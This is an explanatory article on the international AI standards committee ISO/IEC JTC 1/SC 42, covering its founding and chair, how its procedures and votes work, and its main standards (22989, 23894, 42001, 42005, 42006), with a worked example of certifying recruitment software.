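# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: who leads the international AI standards committee, and what it has produced

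## The founding of SC 42 and its chair, Wael William Diab

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence. Its standards set out common definitions, methods and requirements that companies, auditors and governments can adopt. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The committee was founded in 2017 and has had one chair, Wael William Diab. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 75 member countries, 49 of them with full voting duties, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

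### How the committees fit together

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are separate organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Information technology concerns both, so they share one committee for it, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) explains that they do this to avoid duplicate and conflicting standards. SC 42 is JTC 1's subcommittee for AI, and experts in its working groups draft the texts. ISO and IEC each have a technical management board above JTC 1, and both boards must ratify any new subcommittee.

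Each country has one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees under the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued in a single edition for both organisations. A country's national body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States, chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend. In each country, a "mirror committee" works out the national position. Countries outside SC 42 can still vote on the last two drafts of any standard.

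| Post | Who fills it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The secretariat nominates; JTC 1's P-members approve by two-thirds of those voting | Runs meetings, seeks agreement on drafts, oversees planning |
| Committee manager | The national body that holds the secretariat | Circulates drafts, handles comments, records decisions |
| Working group convenor | SC 42, for up to three years at a time, with no limit on terms | Leads the experts who write the drafts |
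| Project editor | SC 42 | Looks after the text of one standard |

A standard starts as a new work item proposal (NP), which the national bodies vote on. If it passes, a working group writes working drafts (WD) until its experts agree that the text can advance. SC 42's members then comment on a committee draft (CD). The draft International Standard (DIS) follows and is the first version that every national body can vote on. A final draft (FDIS) then goes out for approval before publication. Members work by consensus throughout, which means they resolve the substantial objections.

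In April 2019, SC 42 set target dates for ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on what the use of AI means for the people who govern an organisation. The committee draft was due in April 2020, the draft standard in November 2020, the final draft in August 2021 and publication in November 2021 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard came out in April 2022, five months late and three years after SC 42 set the dates. In *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives Part 1*, Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees that from 5 October 2026 a project must reach approval within 36 months, with one extension of up to a year for International Standards. ISO and IEC cancel projects that miss the deadline.

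### Vladivostok, Beijing and "societal concerns"

JTC 1 created SC 42 in October 2017, at its 32nd plenary meeting in Vladivostok. Resolution 12 set up the committee and appointed Diab as its chair. It also made SC 42 responsible for JTC 1's own AI standards and for guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

The proposal then went to the management boards of ISO and IEC. The attached form, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017), recommended five topics: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness, societal concerns, and JTC 1's existing big data work. IEC's board accepted all five, but ISO's board excluded societal concerns from its approval.

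JTC 1's account does not give the board's reasons, but SC 42's reply suggests that the dispute was about scope. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, before its establishment was final. In a resolution passed there, it acknowledged that "societal concerns" was a very broad term, with meanings both inside and outside JTC 1's field, but asked ISO's board to lift the exclusion and enclosed a paper explaining what it had in mind. JTC 1 endorsed the request. ISO's board agreed to it in Resolution 53/2018, and the two boards completed the founding in May 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 noted that IEC did not need to change anything because its original approval had included societal concerns.

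Without the reversal, SC 42 could have written about the robustness of neural networks but would have had weak justification for a document about the ethics of using them. A year later, it approved a project to write one.

### Diab, Huawei and China

Diab's background is in Silicon Valley. Credo AI's *Wael Diab* credits him with more than twenty years as an executive at Fortune 500 companies, more than 885 patents, two degrees in electrical engineering and one in economics from Stanford, and an MBA from Wharton. Quality Digest's *Wael William Diab* describes two decades of standards work alongside a career in telecommunications and networking, but does not name an employer.

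*Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), a June 2018 article for the DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, described Diab as "a senior director at Huawei", the Chinese telecommunications company. SC 42's own lists of officers cannot confirm this, because they give each person's national body but not their employer. They list Diab under the United States and ANSI, which is compatible with the Huawei post, since a person can work for a Chinese company and take part through the American national body. Still, the Huawei post rests on this one article, which is not fully reliable on names. It calls the Chinese convenor of one study group Liu Yuli, while JTC 1's list has Tangli Liu.

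Ding and colleagues' larger claim was about China's influence on the committee. People familiar with the process told them that countries had "hotly contested" the secretariat, which ANSI won. They read the choice of Beijing for the first meeting, and of Diab as chair, as "a consolation of sorts to China". They also pointed to China's 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030, a white paper on AI standards that more than thirty Chinese companies and institutes had helped to write, and a large delegation in Beijing that included Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek. They worried that a committee with a wide remit over social questions, and a strong Chinese presence from the start, might favour government-driven technical organisations over independent civil society groups, which were more prominent in the North American and European debate.

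There is good evidence that China had a strong presence, but weaker evidence that it had control. Nineteen countries had full membership at the time, each with one vote. Of the four groups that the Beijing meeting set up, China led one, and Canada, Ireland and Japan came to lead the others. It is also unclear why a consolation prize for China would be a chair whom the official record lists as American.

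### What a chair can decide

On paper, the chair has little power, which would make the theory matter less. Under the Directives, a chair has no vote, even to break a tie. If the members divide equally, they continue discussing. The chair must "act in a purely international capacity" and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee, but the clause's wording doesn't cover an employer's commercial interest. The committee appoints the convenors, JTC 1 defines the scope, and the national bodies approve the standards. The chair of SC 42 may speak at JTC 1's own meetings but has no vote there.

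The chair can still influence procedure and the agenda by running meetings, summing up the views expressed, guiding the committee manager, and taking what the Directives call "appropriate decisions" on drafts at the committee and enquiry stages. Planning may give the chair more influence than these duties do. Diab has prepared SC 42's business plan for the members to approve, and recently designed the template that its working groups use for their yearly planning. Since October 2026, proposals for new work have had to fit a committee's strategic business plan, so whoever drafts the plan has somewhat more say over what the committee writes.

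ANSI's role as secretariat deserves at least as much attention. ANSI supplies the committee manager, Heather Benko, who prepares and distributes drafts, organises the handling of comments, draws up agendas and records decisions. It can also propose cancelling a project that is badly late. ANSI must be as neutral as the chair, but it does the daily work. Ding and colleagues thought the role important because committees like SC 42 often lack the staff and technical expertise to manage everything themselves.

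### The "ecosystem approach"

As chair, Diab has argued for an approach to AI standards that starts from the premise that AI is "not just one technology" but a range of software and hardware with many uses. Diab (2019) presented this premise in *Artificial Intelligence* at a United Nations telecommunications workshop in Geneva. A single standard for AI would therefore be too vague for a hospital and too narrow for other uses.

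Five years later, Diab (2024) described the process more fully in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*. The committee first looks at the context in which people will use the technology and gathers business, regulatory, policy and ethical requirements, which it translates into technical ones. It then publishes "horizontal" standards, which apply across all sectors, on matters such as terminology, data quality, risk and management. Committees for health, finance or machinery build their own standards on these, as do open-source projects and companies. To keep the horizontal standards general enough, SC 42 checks its work against examples of AI in use, of which it had collected more than 185 by early 2024.

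With a shared vocabulary, a bank and a hospital can use the same auditors and tools, and specialists in medical devices do not have to define machine learning again. ISO gave SC 42 its LDE Award in 2023 for this line of work.

The approach also leans towards adoption. The central diagram in the 2024 talk is captioned "Enabling and Accelerating Wide Adoption while Addressing Concerns", and in the talk, as in the caption, adoption is the goal and concerns are things to deal with on the way. Diab's October 2023 article, "Forging a Positive AI Mindset", had a subtitle promising to dispel fear. The approach offers little support for the view that certain uses of AI should not go ahead at all.

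Translating requirements into technical specifications is the hardest step. This is ordinary engineering when the requirement is about cost or speed, but for fairness it means choosing between conceptions on which countries differ. Ding and colleagues wrote about the committee's scope before Diab had set out his approach in full, but their objection applies to that approach. They saw no agreement on which aspects of AI call for standards, and expected serious disputes once the committee took up social and ethical questions.

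SC 42's breadth also creates practical difficulties. The committee had 35 active projects in February 2024 and 61 by September 2025. Its business plan listed among the difficulties of 2024 maintaining quality while expanding, bringing in consumer and societal interests, and "call fatigue" from overlapping meetings. The committee considers these resolved, citing measures such as training for editors and a survey of national bodies, but acknowledges in the plan that they may persist. ISO does list Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law among the organisations in liaison with the committee. These organisations can send experts or representatives to working groups, but only national bodies can vote.

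### The end of Diab's term

ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. An earlier version of the page gave the end of 2024, so he has received a three-year extension, the longest the Directives allow. An extension, like a first appointment, requires a two-thirds majority of the JTC 1 members voting.

Diab's time as chair, which runs to December 2027, appears to exceed the overall limit. A chair may serve six years, plus extensions of up to three, but no more than nine years in total on the same committee. December 2027 is over ten years after the Vladivostok appointment and about nine years and seven months after the final ratification in May 2018. The total is nine only if ISO counts full calendar years from January 2019. It may well do so, or the extension may have relied on the separate JTC 1 rules that applied until October 2026, or on an exemption, which the management boards can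 grant. In any of these cases, Diab has no ordinary route to another extension.

ISO listed no successor to Diab in June 2026, as the timetable would suggest. A secretariat can nominate a new chair up to a year before the current one leaves, and for SC 42 that window opens at the end of 2026. The person chosen learns the job as "chair-elect" before taking over. At JTC 1's plenary in May 2026, members named chairs-elect for two other subcommittees, SC 7 and SC 34, whose new chairs take over in 2027 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

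JTC 1, the parent committee, will change chairs first. Philip Wennblom chaired it when it met in Chengdu in November 2025, and members there chose Laura Lindsay to succeed him, subject to approval by the two management boards (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025). ISO's board approved her on 7 January 2026. *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (ISO, 2026) lists Lindsay, whom ANSI nominated, as chair-elect for 2026 and chair from 2027 to 2029.

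ANSI could make that nomination because it is the secretariat of both JTC 1 and SC 42. Lisa Rajchel, its committee manager for JTC 1, signed the form that proposed SC 42 in 2017. ANSI will also nominate Diab's successor, and JTC 1, by then under Lindsay, will vote on the nominee. The new Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but do not require them to choose one.

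## Working Group 1 and the first AI standards, 2018–2023

SC 42 created four groups in Beijing in April 2018, but only Working Group 1 (WG 1) could start drafting standards straight away. The other three were study groups, which first look into a subject and report on it. Paul Cotton of Canada convened WG 1 from 2018 until 2024. In March 2019, Diab described the group's remit as developing foundational standards for AI.

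At that point the group had two projects. Wei Wei of Germany edited ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, and Milan Patel of the United Kingdom edited ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. Both came out in 2022. In October 2020 SC 42 gave WG 1 the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001, which has had far more commercial effect than either. The committee reconfirmed Cotton for another term in October 2021. The committee's records attribute decisions to the group as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much he shaped any of these texts.

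### ISO/IEC 22989: what counts as AI

Early drafts of ISO/IEC 22989 contained five definitions of artificial intelligence. Diab reported that WG 1 had replaced them with one by the end of SC 42's Dublin meeting in April 2019. His summary includes neither the wordings nor the reasons for the change. A single definition is more practical because a buyer and a supplier could both follow a standard with five and still disagree about whether it applies to a product.

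The published text (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines artificial intelligence and AI systems separately. Artificial intelligence is a discipline, the "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". An AI system is an "engineered system" that produces results, for example text, forecasts, advice or decisions, in pursuit of goals that people have set for it.

This definition is wide enough to include an expert system with hand-written rules, because it does not require learning. It is also slightly circular, since it defines AI as work on AI systems, and a note adds only that AI systems can use techniques related to AI. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales generates forecasts for an objective that a person chose, and nothing in the wording clearly excludes it. That breadth suits a committee whose standards are supposed to work in every sector.

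Some of the other definitions are narrower than everyday usage. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A driverless taxi that goes where its passenger asks would therefore be automated, not autonomous. The standard also describes the stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, and names the parties involved, such as the "AI producer" that builds a product and the "AI subject" whom the product affects.

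The later standards ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 both list the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, as a normative reference, so readers need it to apply them. Neither has its own definition of an AI system, so any vagueness in the ISO/IEC 22989 definition affects them too. SC 42 supported a request in April 2023 to make ISO/IEC 22989 free, and ISO and IEC now offer it at no charge.

ISO and IEC published the standard four months before ChatGPT appeared, and it had no entry for generative AI, large language models or prompts. *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2023) announced an amendment to fill this gap. The draft amendment (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. It also adds a short passage on AI alignment, the effort to keep a system's use and outcomes in line with human values and expectations. The entry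 for tokens is unconvincing. It describes a token as a unit of content that a model treats as semantically meaningful, although many tokens are word fragments with no meaning of their own.

The amendment is late or close to it. In April 2024, SC 42 extended the project to 36 months and aimed to publish on 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). National bodies voted on the draft between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and in May 2026 ISO/IEC (2025) still listed the project at the close of that vote. The European version is due on 17 March 2027. ISO and its European counterpart, CEN, are handling the text in parallel, so the international version has probably been delayed too. WG 1 has already begun a second amendment, which ISO/IEC date to 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first one ended.

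### ISO/IEC 23894: managing risk

ISO/IEC 23894 came from Working Group 3, not Cotton's group, according to Diab's 2019 list of projects. Working Group 3 covers trustworthiness, and David Filip of Ireland was its convenor. Germany proposed the work in 2018, and Peter Deussen, also of Germany, edited the text. The standard was published in February 2023.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, and follows its structure clause by clause. ISO 31000 sets out principles, a framework for building risk management into an organisation, and a process. The process is to identify risks, analyse them, decide which ones matter, treat those, and then monitor and record the results. Much of ISO/IEC 23894 refers readers to the matching clause of ISO 31000, so an organisation needs both documents to use the advice properly. ISO/IEC 23894 adds guidance on AI to five of the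 eight principles in ISO 31000 and none to the other three (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The additions mostly concern how AI differs from other products. Some systems keep learning after release, so an organisation should expect its risks to change and reassess them. It should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, and talk to outside groups as well as staff, because a system may affect more people than anyone first expected, and those people can help define what fairness means in a given case. The text also covers the loss of human skill as AI supports more decisions, and suggests comparing a new system's risks with those of the system it replaces. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, which ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* presents as the two starting points for identifying risks.

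ISO/IEC 23894 does not define risk itself, but takes its terms from ISO 31000, ISO's risk vocabulary (Guide 73) and ISO/IEC 22989. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The notes to that definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* reproduces, explain that an effect can be positive, negative or both. A product that sells better than expected is therefore a risk in this sense. ISO/IEC 23894 warns in a note that other standards, particularly those on safety, use the word only for bad outcomes.

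The standard lets each organisation choose its objectives and decide how much risk to accept. A company that cares only about fast sales could therefore treat harm to the public as a risk only where it threatened those sales. To limit this, the standard lists objectives such as fairness, privacy and safety, and includes guidance on considering effects on employment, freedom of expression and human rights. The EU's AI Act starts from harm to people rather than from an organisation's objectives.

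No organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 23894, because the document is guidance. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an auditor can fail a company only for not meeting a requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the unmodified European edition, states that any organisation can customise the guidance to its own context. Two companies could therefore follow it and have quite different arrangements.

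ISO has also marked ISO 31000 for revision. SC 42 would have to amend ISO/IEC 23894 to adopt a new edition, because the standard cites the 2018 edition by date.

### ISO/IEC 42001: from advisory group to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the subject at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before work starts on a new management system standard. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and assigned the work to WG 1. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

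A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines, not a piece of software. KPMG (2025), whose member firms advise companies on such systems, describes an AI management system as a way to govern how an organisation designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows either can extend its existing audits and documents. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and terms, and the requirements begin at clause 4.

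| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Set the boundaries of its management system and identify its own role and the parties with a stake in its AI |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility, with top management accountable |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, choose controls, plan for effects on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
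| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures, deal with their causes and keep improving the system |

Annex A then lists controls, the specific measures an organisation can take against its risks. AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* counts 38, which matches the standard's own numbering. The controls fall into nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle, data, information for interested parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The life cycle group is the largest, with nine controls on matters such as testing, deployment and event logs. For technical security, companies usually turn to ISO/IEC 27001.

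Annex A is a checklist rather than a set of compulsory measures. The organisation first decides which controls its risks require, including any it designs itself, and then checks them against the annex for omissions. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. This statement is probably the most informative document in the system for an outsider, but the standard does not require organisations to publish it.

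### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company of sixty people sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. It builds and hosts its own model. Under clause 4, it decides that its management system will cover the ranking product from data collection to customer support, but not the chatbot its staff use for office work. It also lists the interested parties, including employers, who are its customers, and applicants, whom ISO/IEC 22989 calls "AI subjects". Under clause 5, the chief executive signs an AI policy that promises fair treatment of applicants and makes the head of product responsible for it.

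The company then assesses its risks under clause 6. Its model learned from past hiring decisions, and the engineers suspect that it marks down people with career gaps, many of whom are women returning from parental leave. The company decides that the shortlisting rate for each sex must be at least 80% of the rate for the other, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. It tests the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with comparable qualifications. The software shortlists 300 men and 210 women, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's and the model fails.

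A separate impact assessment covers the effects on the people concerned. They lose interviews, perhaps with many employers at once, and may never learn why. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on such assessments. The company removes career gaps from the inputs, retrains the model and repeats the test. The model now shortlists 290 men and 255 women, a ratio of 88%.

The company's statement of applicability includes the controls on data quality, testing, monitoring and information for users. The company excludes the supplier control because it trains and hosts the model itself, and it records that reason. Under clauses 7 and 8, it trains its staff, tells employers not to reject anyone based on the ranking alone, and runs the 80% test every month and after each change to the model.

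Six months later, an employee from another department carries out the internal audit that clause 9 requires. She finds that two of the monthly test results are missing, both from after a software update. The product team runs the missing tests, and the model passes. That corrects the failure, but clause 10 also requires the company to look for the cause. The team finds that the update dropped the test from the release checklist. It restores the test, blocks any release without a result, and checks the following quarter that the block works.

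An outside certifier would review the same material before awarding a certificate, and would return each year to check whether the company was still doing what it had promised. The certifier could raise the two missing months as a fault, but would find it harder to object to the 80% threshold, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no required figure. If the company had chosen 65% and given a plausible reason, the first version of the model would have passed.

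### Who holds a certificate

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey is the usual source, but the sixteen standards in its 2024 edition don't include this one. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 that year and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. These figures show roughly how large the market for management system certificates can become, but not how widely the AI standard has been adopted.

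Several large AI developers hold a certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* reports that Anthropic received one in January 2025, followed by IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport. The handbook calls Anthropic's certificate the first, which cannot be right if Amazon's date is correct. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, says Google Cloud and Microsoft are also certified.

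A certificate applies to a defined scope. Amazon's 2024 certificate covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Amazon and Anthropic were also certified before ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers, in July 2025.

Certification has since spread to companies that mainly use AI or advise others on it. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate in August 2026. The supply of auditors is also growing. BSI, the British standards body, also sells audits. It already had British and Dutch accreditation to certify against the standard, and it obtained American accreditation in March 2026. Small firms may find the documents a burden, and in April 2024 SC 42 approved a proposal for a handbook to help them. The potential market is large, since 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body EVS.

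### Does a certificate make AI safer?

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that it certifies an organisation rather than the models the public is exposed to. A company can have a policy, a risk register and an audit trail and still release a system that discriminates or gives dangerous advice. Certifiers do not really dispute that they are certifying the organisation. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes the certificate as independent verification that an organisation has effective processes for governing AI. It does not guarantee how any particular model will behave.

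Defenders can reply that processes are the right thing to certify because models change quickly. A safety test of one version gives a buyer little information about its replacement three months later, but a routine that requires a new test for every release remains useful. The controls also apply to the model indirectly, through requirements to test it, monitor it and record what happens. In the recruitment example, the audit found a gap in testing that nobody had noticed.

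The reply is a good defence of the standard, since a certified company can show who approved a system and on what evidence. But it doesn't justify taking the certificate to mean that the evidence was good enough, because the company sets its own thresholds. An employer choosing between two certified suppliers of recruitment software would learn more from their thresholds and test results than from knowing that both had passed an audit.

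The public claims of benefit from certification come largely from companies with a commercial interest, and they do not measure whether it reduces harm. Amazon's audit had no findings, which shows that its management system conformed to the standard. KPMG Canada says that certification gave it experience to share with clients. Neither example shows whether certified companies' systems fail less than those of similar uncertified companies, or less than they did before certification.

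## New convenors, certification rules and national votes, 2024–2026

Marta Janczarski of Ireland succeeded Paul Cotton as convenor of Working Group 1 at the start of 2025, for a term that runs to the end of 2027. SC 42 chose her in Versailles in October 2024. Members also appointed the convenors of Working Groups 3 and 4 for the same three years, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

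JTC 1's web page for SC 42 still lists Cotton and the other 2024 officers, but the September 2025 business plan has the newer names.

| Working group | Convenor | Country | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, Foundational standards | Marta Janczarski | Ireland | Paul Cotton (Canada) |
| WG 2, Data | David Boyd, possibly replaced since | United States | Wo Chang (United States) |
| WG 3, Trustworthiness | David Filip | Ireland | None |
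| WG 4, Use cases and applications | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | Japan | Fumihiro Maruyama (Japan) |
| WG 5, Computational approaches | Ning Sun | China | Tangli Liu (China) |

Each convenor's post tends to stay in the same country. Hosokawa and Sun were each secretary of their group under the previous convenor (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Of these five groups, only WG 1's post had definitely moved to another country by September 2025.

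WG 2 may have changed convenor since. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from December, states that Chinese experts convene both WG 2 and WG 5. SESEC, a project partly funded by the European Commission and the European standards bodies, follows standards work in China. The report does not name the WG 2 convenor, and the statement could be a mistake. But SC 42 could have made the change at its Sydney plenary in October 2025, which fell between the two documents. China's national committee had also listed leading roles in data standards among its aims that July. No other change of convenor seems to have followed in 2026.

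SC 42 also has six active joint working groups, one more than it has groups of its own:

- JWG 2, on testing AI systems, works with the software engineering committee SC 7. Both convenors, Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid, are British.
- JWG 3, on health informatics, has Shusaku Tsumoto of Japan as SC 42's convenor.
- JWG 4, on functional safety (keeping equipment safe when something fails), has Riccardo Mariani of Italy.
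- JWG 5, on natural language processing, has Lauriane Aufrant of France and Avashlin Moodley of South Africa.
- JWG 6, on certification schemes for AI systems, has Martina Paul of Switzerland and Graeme Drake of Australia.
- JWG 7, on finance, has Aditya Mohan of Ireland and Jim Northey of the United States.

Joint groups are partly a way of settling which committee writes which standard. In April 2024, SC 7 proposed a standard on testing machine learning that overlapped with one already under way in JWG 2. SC 42 preferred that the project not go ahead, but asked that it be placed in JWG 2 if it did.

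### ISO/IEC 42005: effects on people

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people. ISO and IEC published it in May 2025, three years after SC 42 agreed to put the idea to a ballot. Peter Deussen edited it, and had also edited ISO/IEC 23894 on risk.

ISO/IEC 23894 starts from an organisation's own objectives, but an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 starts from the individuals, groups and societies a system can affect, whether or not they use it.

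The natural time for a first assessment is before release, while the developers can still change the design. But the guidance covers the system's whole life cycle, and an organisation should repeat the assessment when the system's purpose, data or setting changes. Each assessment should consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

The company whose software ranks job applicants would begin its record with the system's purpose, the data and model behind it, and the countries and languages in which employers will use it. It would then identify the people affected, starting with applicants, then recruiters who rely on the ranking, and parents returning to work, who may rank low as a group in a way that no single applicant could notice. It would record the likely benefits and harms for each group, such as a quicker answer or a lost interview, and what it intends to do about them. An employer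 could foreseeably misuse the system by rejecting everyone below a cut-off without reading their CVs, even if the contract forbids it. Someone with the authority to delay the release should then approve the assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires the assessment and ISO/IEC 42005 only advises on how to do it, so an auditor can fail a company for having no assessment but not for using a different method. ISO/IEC 42005 also does not require the company to show the result to the applicants.

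### ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 and edited by Susanne Kuch of Germany, applies to certification bodies, not to the companies they audit. The standard gives accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, AI-specific rules for checking that certification bodies are competent and impartial.

Most of the rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system. A certifier cannot certify a system that it helped a company build. The first audit has two stages, one on documents and readiness and one on what the company does in practice. The yearly checks follow, and a recertification audit takes place every three years.

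ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. Auditors must know how organisations develop and use AI systems and what can go wrong with them, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. In the recruitment example, an auditor who knew only quality management could confirm that the company ran its monthly test, but one who understood machine learning might also ask whether the test data still resembled real applicants.

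Accreditation began before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, because accreditation bodies could already assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certificates issued before July 2025 can still be sound, but certifiers then had no common international rule on what their auditors should know about AI. BSI has accreditation from three countries, but it is unclear how many certifiers now meet ISO/IEC 42006.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 says the new standard can also form part of a scheme for certifying products. JWG 6 is writing a framework for such schemes, ISO/IEC 42007. Product certification would partly answer the objection that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies organisations and not models. But ISO/IEC 42007 is a guide for people who design schemes, so the pass mark for any particular product would have to be set elsewhere.

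### Members and mirror committees

SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025, about 15% more countries than a year earlier. Roughly a third were developing countries. More than 800 experts were registered across its groups, but far fewer attend any one meeting. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 in Sydney, and Indiplomacy (2026) reported more than 250, from over 35 countries, for the April 2026 plenary in Singapore.

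**China** has the best-documented mirror committee. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) lists 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups. The government-affiliated China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariat. The committee had 106 experts registered in SC 42, about 13% of the total if SC 42's figure of 800 is roughly right. More than 600 people from government, companies and universities attended its standards week in July 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* (2025).

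Companies and ministries work closely together on China's position. CESI held a meeting on international AI standards in April 2026, at which Huawei reported on SC 42. Alibaba, SenseTime and others attended, along with officials from three government bodies, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). The participants discussed Chinese companies' weak grasp of foreign rules and the poor coordination between industry and the people who write standards.

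**The United States** decides its position through an AI committee at INCITS, an American standards organisation for information technology. Companies, public agencies and universities can join for a fee, and each member organisation has one vote. ANSI then submits the position.

**Ireland's** national body is the National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI), whose mirror committee draws on volunteers from industry, universities and the public sector and works by consensus. Ireland is small but holds a large share of the posts, with Janczarski, Filip and Mohan each convening a group. To lead the drafting, a country evidently needs only a few people whom other countries trust and whose employers will give them the time, not hundreds of member companies.

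The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) selects India's experts, and its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records what each has done. For WG 1, it lists an academic from the Indian Institute of Technology in Patna, two people from the research institute Wadhwani AI, and one person who takes part in a personal capacity. Both Wadhwani AI entries are marked "No further response". For WG 2, it lists people from the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, the bank Northern Trust and the industry association NASSCOM, among others. Several had contributed to published standards, and one had edited a standard on big data. BIS was evidently trying to keep active experts and remove the rest.

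When a ballot opens, a national body circulates the proposal to its mirror committee, collects comments and tries to agree on one answer. In a 2025 ballot on a programming-language project in another JTC 1 committee, ISO/IEC (2025) recorded whether each country had consulted its stakeholders and whether it would take part in the work. A country that abstained could cite a lack of either national consensus or expert input.

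### One vote: the model description framework

In Versailles, WG 2 recommended a new standard on what the documentation of a machine learning model should contain, so that people who later manage or use the model can understand it. Many AI developers already publish "model cards" for a similar purpose. The proposed project editor was Wanzhong Ma of China.

SC 42 first had to decide whether to hold a ballot. The United Kingdom and the United States objected, and seven countries abstained: Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden. The resolution passed anyway, because consensus does not require unanimity. The record does not include the reasons for the objections.

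The ballot opened on 20 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25623*, and was due to run for twelve weeks, until about 12 February 2025. To pass, a new project needs yes votes from two-thirds of the P-members voting, excluding abstentions. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five P-members must also commit to working on it. Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) gives the result of an earlier vote on whether to launch a proposal about generative AI risks. There were 23 votes for, 6 against and 11 abstentions, so approval was 23 out of 29, or 79.3%.

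If 40 countries had taken part in the ballot on model descriptions and the same seven had abstained, 22 of the remaining 33 would have had to vote yes. Twelve votes against would have stopped the project, so Britain and America would have needed ten other countries to vote no with them.

The opponents did not find enough support to stop the project. SC 42 does not appear to have published the tally, but *ISO/IEC AWI 25623*, from the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that the project joined the work programme on 29 April 2025, so it must have met both conditions. The opponents can try again when national bodies vote on the draft standard, which ISO says needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. If SESEC is right about WG 2, the project now has a Chinese convenor as well as a Chinese editor.

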